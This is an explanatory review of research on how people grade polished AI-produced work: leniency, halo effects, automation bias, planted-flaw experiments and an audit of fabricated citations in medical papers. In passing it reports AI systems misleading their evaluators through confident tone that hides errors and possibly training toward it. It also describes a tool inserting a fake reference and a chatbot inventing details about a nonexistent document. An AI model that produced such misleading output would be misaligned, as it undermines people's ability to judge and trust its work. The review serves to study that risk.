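# Automation bias and leniency in human grading of polished AI-produced work

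## What does it mean to grade machine-produced work too leniently?

People grade AI output for many purposes. Developers ask experts to compare two models' reports, programmers decide whether to accept generated code, teachers mark essays that a chatbot may have written, and journal referees read manuscripts that a model helped to draft. Language models usually write clearly, format neatly and spell correctly, whether or not the content is right. A grader who judges the presentation instead of checking the content will give marks that are too high or miss mistakes. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem for about a century, under names such as leniency, the halo effect and automation bias. Most of their classic work concerned ratings of people, or operators watching instruments.

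In an invented example, a retailer is thinking of closing a warehouse, and a logistics expert marks two memos on the question out of ten. The memos contain the same figures, reasoning and recommendation, and both make the real mistake of leaving out the penalty for ending the lease early. One memo is rough, with typing errors, a cramped table and a conclusion that only appears on the second page. The other opens with a crisp summary and reads smoothly to the end. The expert gives the rough memo 4.9 and the fluent one 6.4. Some of that difference may be fair, since a manager has to read the memo, but how much depends on what the marks are supposed to reward.

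### Polish, substance and leniency

Polish means the surface features of a piece of work: clarity, flow, grammar, formatting, length and confident tone. Substance means whether the work is correct, complete, sound and fit for its purpose. The missing lease penalty is a fault of substance, which formatting can't fix. But the two can overlap. If the table is so cramped that a reader can't tell this year's costs from last year's, the memo is also less fit for its purpose. Whoever writes the rubric (the stated standard for the marks) has to decide beforehand whether such faults count as polish or substance.

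Leniency means giving higher marks, or flagging fewer faults, than the stated standard warrants. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on rating quality and found several incompatible definitions. Some researchers meant a rating above what the person's performance deserved. Others meant an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, which is much easier to compute because nobody has to know what the performance deserved. Saal and colleagues pointed out that the midpoint definition assumes average performance sits in the middle of the scale, while employers select and train people to perform above it. The same problem arises with AI output, where high marks may come from a lenient grader or from good work. To call a mark lenient, one needs independent evidence of what the work deserved, such as an answer key, a slower review by several experts,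 or a planted error, meaning a known fault that an experimenter puts into the work to see whether graders find it.

A grader can flag too few faults for two reasons. She may have low sensitivity, meaning that she is bad at telling flawed work from sound work, like an expert who never thinks of the lease. Or she may have a high criterion, meaning that she wants a lot of evidence before she calls anything flawed, even when she has doubts. An expert with a high criterion might wonder about the lease, then suppose that such a careful writer must have checked it.

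The halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. An expert who marks the fluent memo higher for its reasoning, when the reasoning is identical, is showing a halo effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguished a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, people use their overall impression to fill in what they don't know or to interpret what is ambiguous. In the strong version, the impression changes their judgement even of things they have full information about. To test for the strong version, they showed 118 students one of two recorded interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm recording found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing. Another group, who watched with the sound off, rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both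 recordings, so the difference came from what he had said. Most of the students they asked denied that liking him had affected their ratings.

Either version could affect how an expert grades the memos. If she skims, she is guessing at the parts she didn't read, and the weak version is enough to mislead her. Only the strong version would mislead an expert who reads every line, because she has the full analysis in front of her. The denials in the experiment also suggest that asking an expert whether the writing swayed her won't reveal much.

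High marks on every criterion don't prove a halo effect, though. *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* distinguishes true halo, where the qualities really do go together in the work, from illusory halo, where the grader's overall impression makes them seem to. A stronger AI model may well both write and reason better than a weaker one, which is why the example holds the analysis fixed.

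### What automation bias covers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way and reports that it persists with new AI tools. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka called its two forms omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without verifying it or despite contradictory information. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18.

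In that experiment, the machine advised students who were watching the plane. Grading machine-made work is different, and it helps to distinguish the ways the two memos could reach the expert.

In blinded grading, the grader receives both memos without being told who or what wrote them. If she doesn't realize that a language model wrote the fluent one, any undeserved extra marks must come from the text itself, probably from its polish.

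Suppose someone tells a grader that a machine wrote a memo. Her mark may change whether or not that is true. The label effect is the change in a mark caused by telling graders that a person or a machine made the work. It can be negative, since some graders think less of work they believe a machine made.

Or she may have to confirm or overrule a verdict from an automated grader, which is a language model that marks work in place of a person. The automated grader has already given the memo an eight and listed no faults. If she passes the memo because the automated grader didn't flag the lease, she has made a classic omission error. The bias here is deference to a machine's advice, and it would be present even if a person had written the memo and both memos were equally rough.

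A grader can easily be wrong about whether a machine produced the work she is grading. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people on average don't distinguish AI-generated content from human work reliably better than chance, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices. In several of the reviewed studies, evaluators mistook AI-generated documents for human writing and also thought them better. Deference to machines can't explain high marks from such graders, because they believe a person did the work.

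Some of the classic research on automation bias should apply to grading. People check less when they think something competent has already checked, so an expert who believes the memo came from a capable model may assume the model has already checked the lease. Advice and finished work also overlap in practice. Researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one shouldn't. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains security holes. The code is both work under review and a suggestion about what to do next.

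The flight simulation differed from grading in ways that call for new evidence. The students knew their gauges were always right, so they could catch the aid's mistakes at a glance, whereas the expert would have to read the lease to check the memo. The students also knew that a machine was advising them, which a blinded grader doesn't. And the aid issued short notices about events and what to do about them, so the experiment couldn't show whether better prose would have made the students trust it more. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies fluent explanations as a difference between language models and older automated advice, because they come with the output and make it seem more credible. An effect of polish is therefore plausible, but demonstrating it would take an experiment that varies the polish while keeping the substance and the stated source the same.

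### When presentation is part of the job

Graders can be right to reward good presentation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabelled work products, such as reports, slide decks and spreadsheets, some made by people and some by AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Besides correctness, the graders often considered structure, style, format and aesthetics, which is reasonable when judging something like a slide deck. More than half of the PDF files that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced had black squares on the page. A grader is right to mark such a file down, because a client would send it back.

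The same 2025 test also shows how much presentation can matter. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models compared, with 47.6 percent of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the human expert's. It stood out for aesthetics, and GPT-5 for accuracy. The headline figures come from rankings of whole deliverables, with no stated weight for presentation. Since there is nothing to compare with the weight graders actually gave it, the results don't show that they were too lenient toward good-looking work.

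Later instructions for the same kind of task are a little more explicit. *WorkFactory* (2026) reproduces the prompt for an automated grader on a version of the test called GDPval-AA. The prompt lists correctness, completeness, usability, professional quality and faithfulness to the requested deliverables as criteria, and forbids inferring from style which model did the work. That precaution is sensible, because Patwardhan and colleagues had scrubbed the file names but warned that graders might still have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its first-person phrasing. However, the criteria have no weights, so it is unclear how much "professional quality" should count against a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

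Sometimes the rubric itself puts a lot of weight on form. In Park and Han's *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean literature students marked 24 essays by language models and six by school pupils. The models' essays averaged 71.79 out of 100 and the pupils' 53.44. Spelling norms and suitable register accounted for 44.7 percent of the 18.35-point gap, and the models' essays always got full marks for spelling. The pupils led or tied for the lead on creativity and natural phrasing, though agreement among the readers was poor on both. Half of the rubric's points were for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official framework the readers started from.

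That evidence doesn't show that these readers were lenient. They may have applied the rubric faithfully, and an essay without spelling mistakes deserves its spelling marks. If the total overstates the quality of the models' essays, the problem is the rubric, and stricter graders wouldn't fix it. The sample is also tiny, and the readers were guessing at each essay's source while they marked it, so the study can't isolate the effect of the text.

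### A simple formula for a mark

The different influences are easier to keep apart in a formula:

mark = a × substance + b × polish + c × believed machine source + grader's general severity + noise

Substance and polish are the scores the work deserves on each count. The weights a and b are the ones the grader actually uses, which may differ from the rubric's. "Believed machine source" is 1 if the grader thinks a machine did the work and 0 if she doesn't, so c is the number of marks this belief adds or takes away. General severity is a constant for each grader, negative for a harsh one and positive for a lenient one. Noise is everything else, such as tiredness or the order in which she read the memos.

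Adding up the parts like this is standard in research on exam marking. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* sets out a widely used version, in which a student's ability, an item's difficulty and a rater's severity combine additively on an underlying scale. Marks relate non-linearly to that scale, so the formula above is a simplification. The formula also has no separate terms for central tendency, where graders avoid the ends of the scale, or drift, where their standards shift over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists both of these old problems alongside severity and halo in essay marking.

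Now back to the memos. Suppose the rubric's weights are 0.9 for substance and 0.1 for presentation. Both memos deserve 5 for substance. For presentation, the rough memo deserves 4 and the fluent one 9. The correct marks are then:

- rough memo: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9
- fluent memo: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4

The rubric gives presentation a weight of 0.1, so five points of polish justify a gap of 0.5. The expert gave the memos 4.9 and 6.4, a gap of 1.5, which is 1.0 more than the rubric justifies. The memos have the same substance and the same grader, so if she also holds the same belief about who wrote them, the gap reflects only polish and noise. Leaving noise aside, five points of polish added 1.5 to the mark, so b is 0.3, three times the rubric's weight. Leniency towards polish means that b is larger than the weight the rubric gives to presentation.

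In practice, one pair of marks would prove very little, because noise alone could produce a difference of that size. Even the professionals in GDPval agreed with one another on only 71 percent of comparisons. Estimating b properly takes many marks and a careful study design.

The gap also can't show which memo got the wrong mark. If the expert had given 3.9 and 5.4, the gap would again be 1.5, but the fluent memo would have the mark it deserved and the rough one would have lost a point unfairly. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank the memos, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the fluent memo is good enough to use.

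It is also unclear from b alone how the excess came about. The expert may value presentation more than the rubric allows. Or she may apply the rubric's weights exactly, but a halo effect from the memo's fluency raises her substance score from 5 to about 6.1, which adds the same 1.0 to the total. A reminder of the weights might help in the first case but would do nothing in the second.

The excess matters most when it changes which memo ranks higher. Suppose the fluent memo contains another mistake and deserves only 4 for substance. Under the rubric it now gets 4.5 and should rank below the rough memo, which gets 4.9. With b at 0.3, the mistake lowers the fluent memo's grade by 0.9, but its polish adds 1.5 more than the rough memo's does, so it finishes 0.6 ahead.

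Developers use comparisons like that to decide which model is better and to train models on human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Independent evaluators publish rankings based on them. Teachers and journals need individual marks to be right, because each grade or acceptance depends on one. Employers also need individual judgements to be right. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time and money a firm could save if an expert tries a model first, reviews its output, and does the task herself when the output isn't satisfactory. Those savings depend on her noticing when the output is unsatisfactory.

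## Does polished work get higher marks than its content earns?

People's work that is well written is usually also well reasoned, so it is hard to tell which quality a grader is rewarding. A language model can write up a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so researchers can now study work in which the quality of the writing doesn't match the quality of the content.

### Wrong answers that read better

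Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time of the trial in 2023, would get it wrong. The consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. Pasting the instructions and both files into GPT-4 would produce the wrong recommendation.

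Among the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent got the case right, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 alone and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting.

Business students with grading experience and other consultants from the firm then marked the recommendations from one to ten for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Compared with the unaided consultants, who averaged 5.86, the GPT-4 group scored 17.9 percent higher and the group with the introduction to prompting scored 25.1 percent higher, even though it was wrong most often.

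The advantage held when only wrong answers were compared. Unaided consultants who got the case wrong averaged 5.33, and AI added between 1.4 and 1.8 points. Unaided consultants who got it right averaged 5.95. A wrong recommendation written with AI therefore scored around 7, about a point more than a right one written without it. This figure is rough because the estimates of AI's effect adjust for the consultants' backgrounds and earlier marks, and because only about 20 of the 105 wrong answers came from people working without AI.

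The researchers asked the graders about coherence and didn't tell them the right answer, so this result doesn't show that polish fooled them. A recommendation can be clear, well organised and wrong, and a grader who gives it a seven for coherence has followed the rubric. The trial does show that AI help can raise coherence while lowering correctness. It didn't test whether someone acting on a recommendation, such as a chief executive, would mistake its coherence for a sign that it was correct.

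The other 385 consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Graders gave the AI groups' work marks about 30 and 34 percent higher than the unaided group's. Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for the number of spelling and grammar mistakes, and the results were almost unchanged, so cleaner spelling and grammar didn't explain the gap. Better organisation or tone still could, because the adjustment didn't cover them.

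In a further check, design students with footwear experience rated individual shoe ideas for creativity and were told to ignore spelling and grammar. The AI groups' lead shrank to about 12 and 14 percent. The original graders may have rewarded presentation. But the design students also knew more about shoes, judged single ideas from one question, and marked only creativity, so any of these differences could have reduced the lead.

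### Varying the mistakes and the style

A more direct test is to vary the mistakes and the style separately and see how each affects the marks. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did this with short answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4 write a correct answer to each question, then versions with factual errors and versions with the spelling or grammar of someone learning English. Each version was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. They checked the answers by hand and revised those that lacked the intended flaws.

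Graders saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie. The graders were 377 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and 20 "experts", who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the questions' subjects.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each type of answer starts at 1000 and gains or loses points as it wins or loses comparisons. If one type is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half, is:

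expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

These were the ratings for the main types:

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
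| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

Among crowd workers, bad grammar lowered an otherwise correct answer's score by 76 points, and several major factual errors lowered it by 66. By the formula, a 66-point gap means they would favour the correct answer over the one with major errors only 59 percent of the time. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented practice called "Floga", which combines yoga with playing the flute.

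The experts did much better. They took off 270 points for major errors and only 54 for bad grammar, so they would favour the correct answer about 83 percent of the time. Wu and Aji's main claim, that graders penalise factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar, describes the crowd workers well but fits the experts only for answers with a single minor error.

The crowd workers seem to have noticed how the answers looked but mostly didn't check whether they were true. Cutting an answer to 50 words lowered its score by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts, and the crowd penalised bad grammar slightly more than the experts did. Only the penalty for major factual errors was much smaller with the crowd, by about three quarters. The interface held workers on each page for 20 seconds but didn't make them read, so some may have clicked at random. Random clicking doesn't explain this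 pattern, however, because it would have pulled every type of answer towards 1000 and shrunk all the gaps in about the same proportion.

The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their ratings are less precise than they appear in the table. The preference for longer answers is also not clearly a bias, because fifty extra words can hold useful advice and the graders had no guidance on how much detail was enough.

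Wu and Aji suspected that the single verdict was part of the problem, so they repeated the exercise with separate verdicts for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Even when judging accuracy alone, the crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors almost as high as short correct answers (955 versus 963).

The experts could tell the answers apart on accuracy, but their other marks were not fully independent of accuracy either. They rated the language of long answers with major factual errors at 1010, well below the correct answers (1109) and below even the misspelt ones (1039), although the answers with factual errors contained no deliberate language mistakes. With so few comparisons, this may be noise. If the difference is real, it is a halo effect from content to style, the reverse of the usual worry that good style raises marks for content.

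### Confident answers and their errors

Models now rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, so confident tone is a more relevant kind of polish. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied it directly in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

Hosking and colleagues first examined what an overall score captures. One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group gave the same texts an overall score from one to five. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, mostly written by language models. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered it much less.

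The researchers also included some answers written for a different request. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions asked for factual errors "regardless of what the request said". The crowd workers still found more factual errors in them. Apparently, their bad impression of the answers affected how they judged the facts.

In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unsure, to use complex language, or to use childishly simple language. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

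Crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.3 percent of the answers written without instructions about style, while the researchers found them in 20.3 percent. The figures were 2.2 and 24.6 percent for assertive answers, and 7.1 and 12.5 percent for cautious ones. The crowd workers therefore judged the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the opposite of what the researchers found.

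Complex language had no such effect. Crowd workers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones (4.4 and 5.1 percent), and the researchers found fewer in the complex ones (18.6 against 25 percent). So we shouldn't assume that every surface feature creates undeserved trust.

The style instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused more often, though the researchers left refusals out of these figures. The researchers' own marks are therefore important, because they make it possible to compare the errors crowd workers reported with the errors that were there. Hosking and colleagues accept that these marks are not strictly unbiased, since the people who made them had proposed the hypothesis, but it would take a lot of bias to explain the difference between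 2.2 and 24.6 percent.

The crowd workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but few could have looked up every claim in the time they seem to have taken. They earned £0.60 for marking two answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Hosking and colleagues also examined how training on such preferences might affect a model. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, though that could partly be because confidence is more justified in better answers. At a given quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was tuned on preference scores by a different method. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but the evidence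 is weak because the two models also differed in size, data and developer. Two of the three researchers also worked for Cohere, whose model was the more "humble" of the two.

Both experiments used models from 2023, and current models would not recommend Floga. The findings about graders should stay true for longer than the findings about models, because people still read quickly and find it tiresome to check facts. It is harder to say how large the effects would be with current models, because better models make fewer mistakes for a grader to overlook, but the remaining ones probably take more effort to find.

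### Stories, where there is little to check

In a more recent experiment with 1,682 adults, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three short stories by human authors with three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. They told readers, sometimes falsely, whether a person or a machine had written the stories. The ChatGPT stories got higher average ratings for both quality and engagement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Sarcone's blog post *When AI Writes What We Want to Read* puts the difference at 6 percent for quality and 8 percent for engagement.

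Accounts conflict on how many stories each participant read. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that each read one, while Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that each read all six. In either case, there were only three stories by ChatGPT and three by human authors. With more than a thousand readers, the study can measure quite precisely how much people like those six stories, but three from each source are too few to represent everything ChatGPT or human authors write.

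An experiment with far more stories had a different result. In *I ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories, half by ChatGPT and half by students who weren't professional writers, and gave each of 380 readers one story. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but were less absorbed by the ChatGPT stories.

Even if readers do prefer AI fiction, they aren't necessarily overrating it. Omitting the lease penalty is a fault in the warehouse memo, however well the memo reads. A short story has no comparable fact that it must include, and clear, flowing prose is much of what its readers want.

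The usual standard for what a story deserves is the opinion of trained readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI imitations of authors' styles with work by expert human writers. One of the researchers summarised the results in a University of Michigan interview, *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing usually preferred the human prose, while lay readers often gave the AI's higher marks, perhaps because of its surface quality. After the researchers trained the model further on an author's own books, the trained readers often chose the AI's work too, for overall quality as well as style. Their earlier preference for the human prose evidently depended on the writing itself,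 since it went away when the AI's writing improved.

### Graders who preferred the human's work

Fluent AI text doesn't always get higher marks than human writing. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara et al., 2026), ten headache specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary on a clinical question. Three language models, supplied with research abstracts, answered the same ten questions. Each specialist then marked the summaries for five questions other than their own, without being told who wrote them. They took off a point for every flaw they found in correctness, completeness and conciseness, and marked usefulness separately.

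The human summary came first in 26 of 50 rankings, and one of the three AI summaries came first in the other 24. But the specialists didn't score clearly higher than the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet. Their marks were almost identical for correctness (9.14 for the specialists and 9.12 for Sonnet) and identical for conciseness. The largest gap, in usefulness (8.14 against 7.34), fell just short of statistical significance. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the specialists on all four measures.

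Several of the human summaries were less polished. Reviewers mentioned typing errors, choppy sentences and a treatment described as "inhalation of 100%" without naming the substance. Some reviewers treated an absence of mistakes as a sign of AI. The reviewers knew the field well enough to judge substance, and they valued summaries that chose the right studies, interpreted them and anticipated what a doctor would need to know.

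The reviewers could often guess the source, however. They identified the human summary in 32 of 50 attempts, whereas random guessing among four summaries would give about 12 or 13. Some of the preference may therefore be a label effect, with specialists favouring what they believed was a colleague's work. But at least one reviewer found a GPT-4o summary perhaps more useful than the one they believed was human, because it gave dosing ranges.

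Guessing the source was even easier in an experiment on argumentative writing. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate the reasoning in two passages about family education and critical thinking. The same student had submitted both, one written on his own and the other with Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan. About nine in ten raters could tell which was which. About 54 percent rated the human passage higher, 25 percent rated the AI passage higher, and the rest rated them equally.

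This result may not count against a bias towards polish, because Cun and colleagues describe the human passage as more fluent and vivid than the AI one, but weakly reasoned. The AI passage was dry and clearly structured, and contained made-up evidence. According to the researchers, readers who preferred the human passage tended to mistake its smoothness for logic, and readers who preferred the AI passage believed the invented studies were real. If they are right, both groups relied on surface features instead of the argument.

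The marks offer some support. Eighty of the students had just heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument, and they gave the human passage 3.78 out of five, compared with 4.20 from the 49 who hadn't. The AI passage got about the same mark from both groups, 3.46 and 3.56. The lecture may have taught students to discount an engaging style. But the students who heard it were in undergraduate writing classes and the others were on a master's course, so the groups differed in other ways too. The students also marked only one pair of passages, which limits what the result can show.

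### Expertise, checking and the choice of opponent

The evidence for a bias is strongest where lay graders quickly mark short factual answers, as in the experiments by Wu and Aji and by Hosking and colleagues. The researchers manipulated only model-written texts, so the result doesn't depend on which human writers the AI was compared with. Other studies compare AI with particular people: experienced specialists who knew that colleagues would judge their summaries, students writing stories, or one student revising a paper. Their results depend as much on the choice of those people as on the graders.

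Expertise seems to help, judging by the experts who caught the major errors in Wu and Aji's study, but it doesn't reliably turn graders against AI text. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline describe an earlier experiment by Ayers and colleagues (2023), in which healthcare professionals rated answers to medical questions without knowing the source. The professionals rated ChatGPT's answers higher in quality than physicians', though ChatGPT's may simply have been better.

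The type of judgement also matters. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and said whether they agreed with them. Overall, they showed no preference between justifications written by humans and by language models. But agreeing with a justification is different from marking its quality, because a reader can admire an argument for a choice she rejects.

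The results probably differ in large part because some graders had more chance to check accuracy. Hosking's crowd workers spent under three minutes on a pair of answers, and Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The headache specialists spent more than 120 hours on 200 summaries, or over half an hour each, and averaged almost 22 years of experience in their field. Because they had both more time and more knowledge, we can't tell from these studies which protected them. Wu and Aji's experiment suggests that graders don't always need special knowledge, since anyone who stops to think can reject ten cups of coffee a day.

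General expertise may not be enough to catch less obvious errors. The graders at Boston Consulting Group were good at consulting, but nobody had told them which brand was right, and they would have had to work through the spreadsheet and interviews to find out.

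## Do graders miss faults in polished work?

The expert who gave the fluent warehouse memo 6.4 may have overlooked the missing lease penalty, or noticed it and forgiven it. Her mark doesn't show which. To learn what graders notice, researchers have to know which faults a piece of work contains and record which ones each grader reports.

### A proposal with two planted flaws

In an experiment, the research group at Atlassian, a workplace software company, asked 903 office workers to review a draft proposal presented as a colleague's. The proposal was to build a self-help site for employees to reduce the number of requests to an IT help desk. The researchers had planted two flaws. The proposal included no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests.

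Each reviewer saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The first was rough. AI had polished the second by correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third was the polished version with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

Polish made reviewers 22 percent less likely to flag the missing plan, 15 percent less likely to flag the wrong measure of success, and 18 percent less willing to offer criticism. It also made them 1.7 times as likely to think the author had put in a lot of effort and 2.5 times as likely to think the draft was close to final.

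The reviewers spent 62 percent more time on the polished version and read it 31 percent more slowly, so they didn't miss the flaws by rushing. Both figures can be right only if the polished version was also longer. It had roughly 12 percent more words if "slower" means 31 percent fewer words per minute, or about 24 percent more if it means 31 percent more time per word. Some reviewers may have missed the flaws because they had more words and more jargon to get through, rather than because the document impressed them. An author who used AI to make a draft shorter and plainer might not see the same effect.

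Atlassian reports that the "Early Draft" label almost entirely removed the problem. Reviewers were as willing to criticise the labelled version as the rough one, and the share who thought the proposal was close to final fell from 37 to 21 percent. The share who rated the author's effort high rose from 64 to 69 percent. But Atlassian doesn't report how many reviewers of the labelled version found each flaw. Reviewers who spot a problem in a document that looks finished may decide it is too late to mention it, so the label could make them more willing to speak up without helping them notice more flaws. The label also came with a request for feedback, which might have worked just as well alone.

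Managers and people aged 46 or over found about as many flaws in the polished version as in the rough one, while entry-level staff and people under 30 found far fewer in the polished one. Atlassian concludes that experience protects reviewers, which is plausible because managers have probably seen internal websites go unused. However, splitting 903 people by version and then by age or rank leaves fairly small groups, in which a real effect can easily go unnoticed.

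The size of the main effect is also uncertain, because Atlassian reports only relative changes in detection. With about 300 reviewers per version, a 22 percent drop could mean that 150 people flagged the missing plan in the rough version and 117 in the polished one, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance. It could also mean 30 and 23, which could easily happen by chance. A language model classified whether each written answer mentioned a flaw, and it may have made mistakes. All the reviewers read the same proposal, so the results might differ for a budget or a piece of code.

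The larger of the two drops was for the flaw that was an omission. Doctors who check machine-drafted notes also struggle with omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions were particularly hard to catch, because the doctor has to think of what isn't on the page. But Atlassian's proposal contained only one omission and one other flaw, so the gap between 22 and 15 percent may have nothing to do with the type of flaw.

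### Length and references as signs of quality

Atlassian's figures don't show what the reviewers were paying attention to when they missed a flaw. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked at this more closely, on a much smaller scale, in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two analysts then judged the same answers themselves before reviewing the evaluators' scores and comments.

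The study had three rounds. In the first, the evaluators scored answers to ten questions about real events, giving separate scores for criteria such as correctness, depth, relevance and bias. The second used seven everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay. For the third, the researchers wrote six prompts designed to mislead, several of them about things that don't exist, and asked the evaluators only to report errors.

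The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. They often wanted more detail than the question asked for, and they rarely objected to irrelevant material. One prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. Mistral's LeChat recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then. The evaluators seldom reported such problems. In the second round, they sometimes gave high credibility scores to answers with weak sources or broken links.

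The evaluators also merged criteria that the form listed separately. Their comments under correctness were about depth, and their comments under relevance were about consistency. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators reduced a detailed form to a few overall impressions. This looks like a halo effect, but the form itself may be the cause, because some of its criteria overlap. For example, an answer that is out of date is usually also incorrect.

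One prompt in the third round asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, a document the researchers had invented. Google's Gemini correctly answered that the charter didn't exist, then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported a problem. The error is easy to miss because the answer begins with a correction, which makes it look careful.

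This study is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. It had only three evaluators, all from the research team, and they often disagreed. One answer about a train journey got the lowest possible relevance score from one evaluator, a middling score from another and the highest from the third. Nobody compared a long answer with a short one that made the same points, so the long answers may have deserved some of the credit they received. Oliveira and colleagues connect their results to automation bias, but the evaluators knew that every answer came from a chatbot, so the results can't separate trust in machines from the effect of a long, well-organised text.

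### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles, the names of real researchers and perfect formatting. Researchers can later check whether the cited papers exist, even across millions of references, and so see how well authors, reviewers and editors catch faults in their ordinary work.

Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, nearly published a reference to a nonexistent source himself. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that he routinely used AI tools to tidy the grammar and formatting of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted one, the journal asked about the reference, which he hadn't realised was a problem. The tool had inserted it, although it was supposed to improve only the paper's polish.

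Topaz and his colleagues then audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023 and reported the results in *Fabricated citations* (*The Lancet*, May 2026). They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread over 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 from January to mid-February 2026. The automated checker had a precision of 91 percent, so perhaps one in eleven of the references it flagged was a false alarm.

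In the worst example, 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery were fake. Each fake suited the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Most affected papers had only one or two fakes, which suggests carelessness more than fraud. However, Topaz's team also found patterns typical of paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

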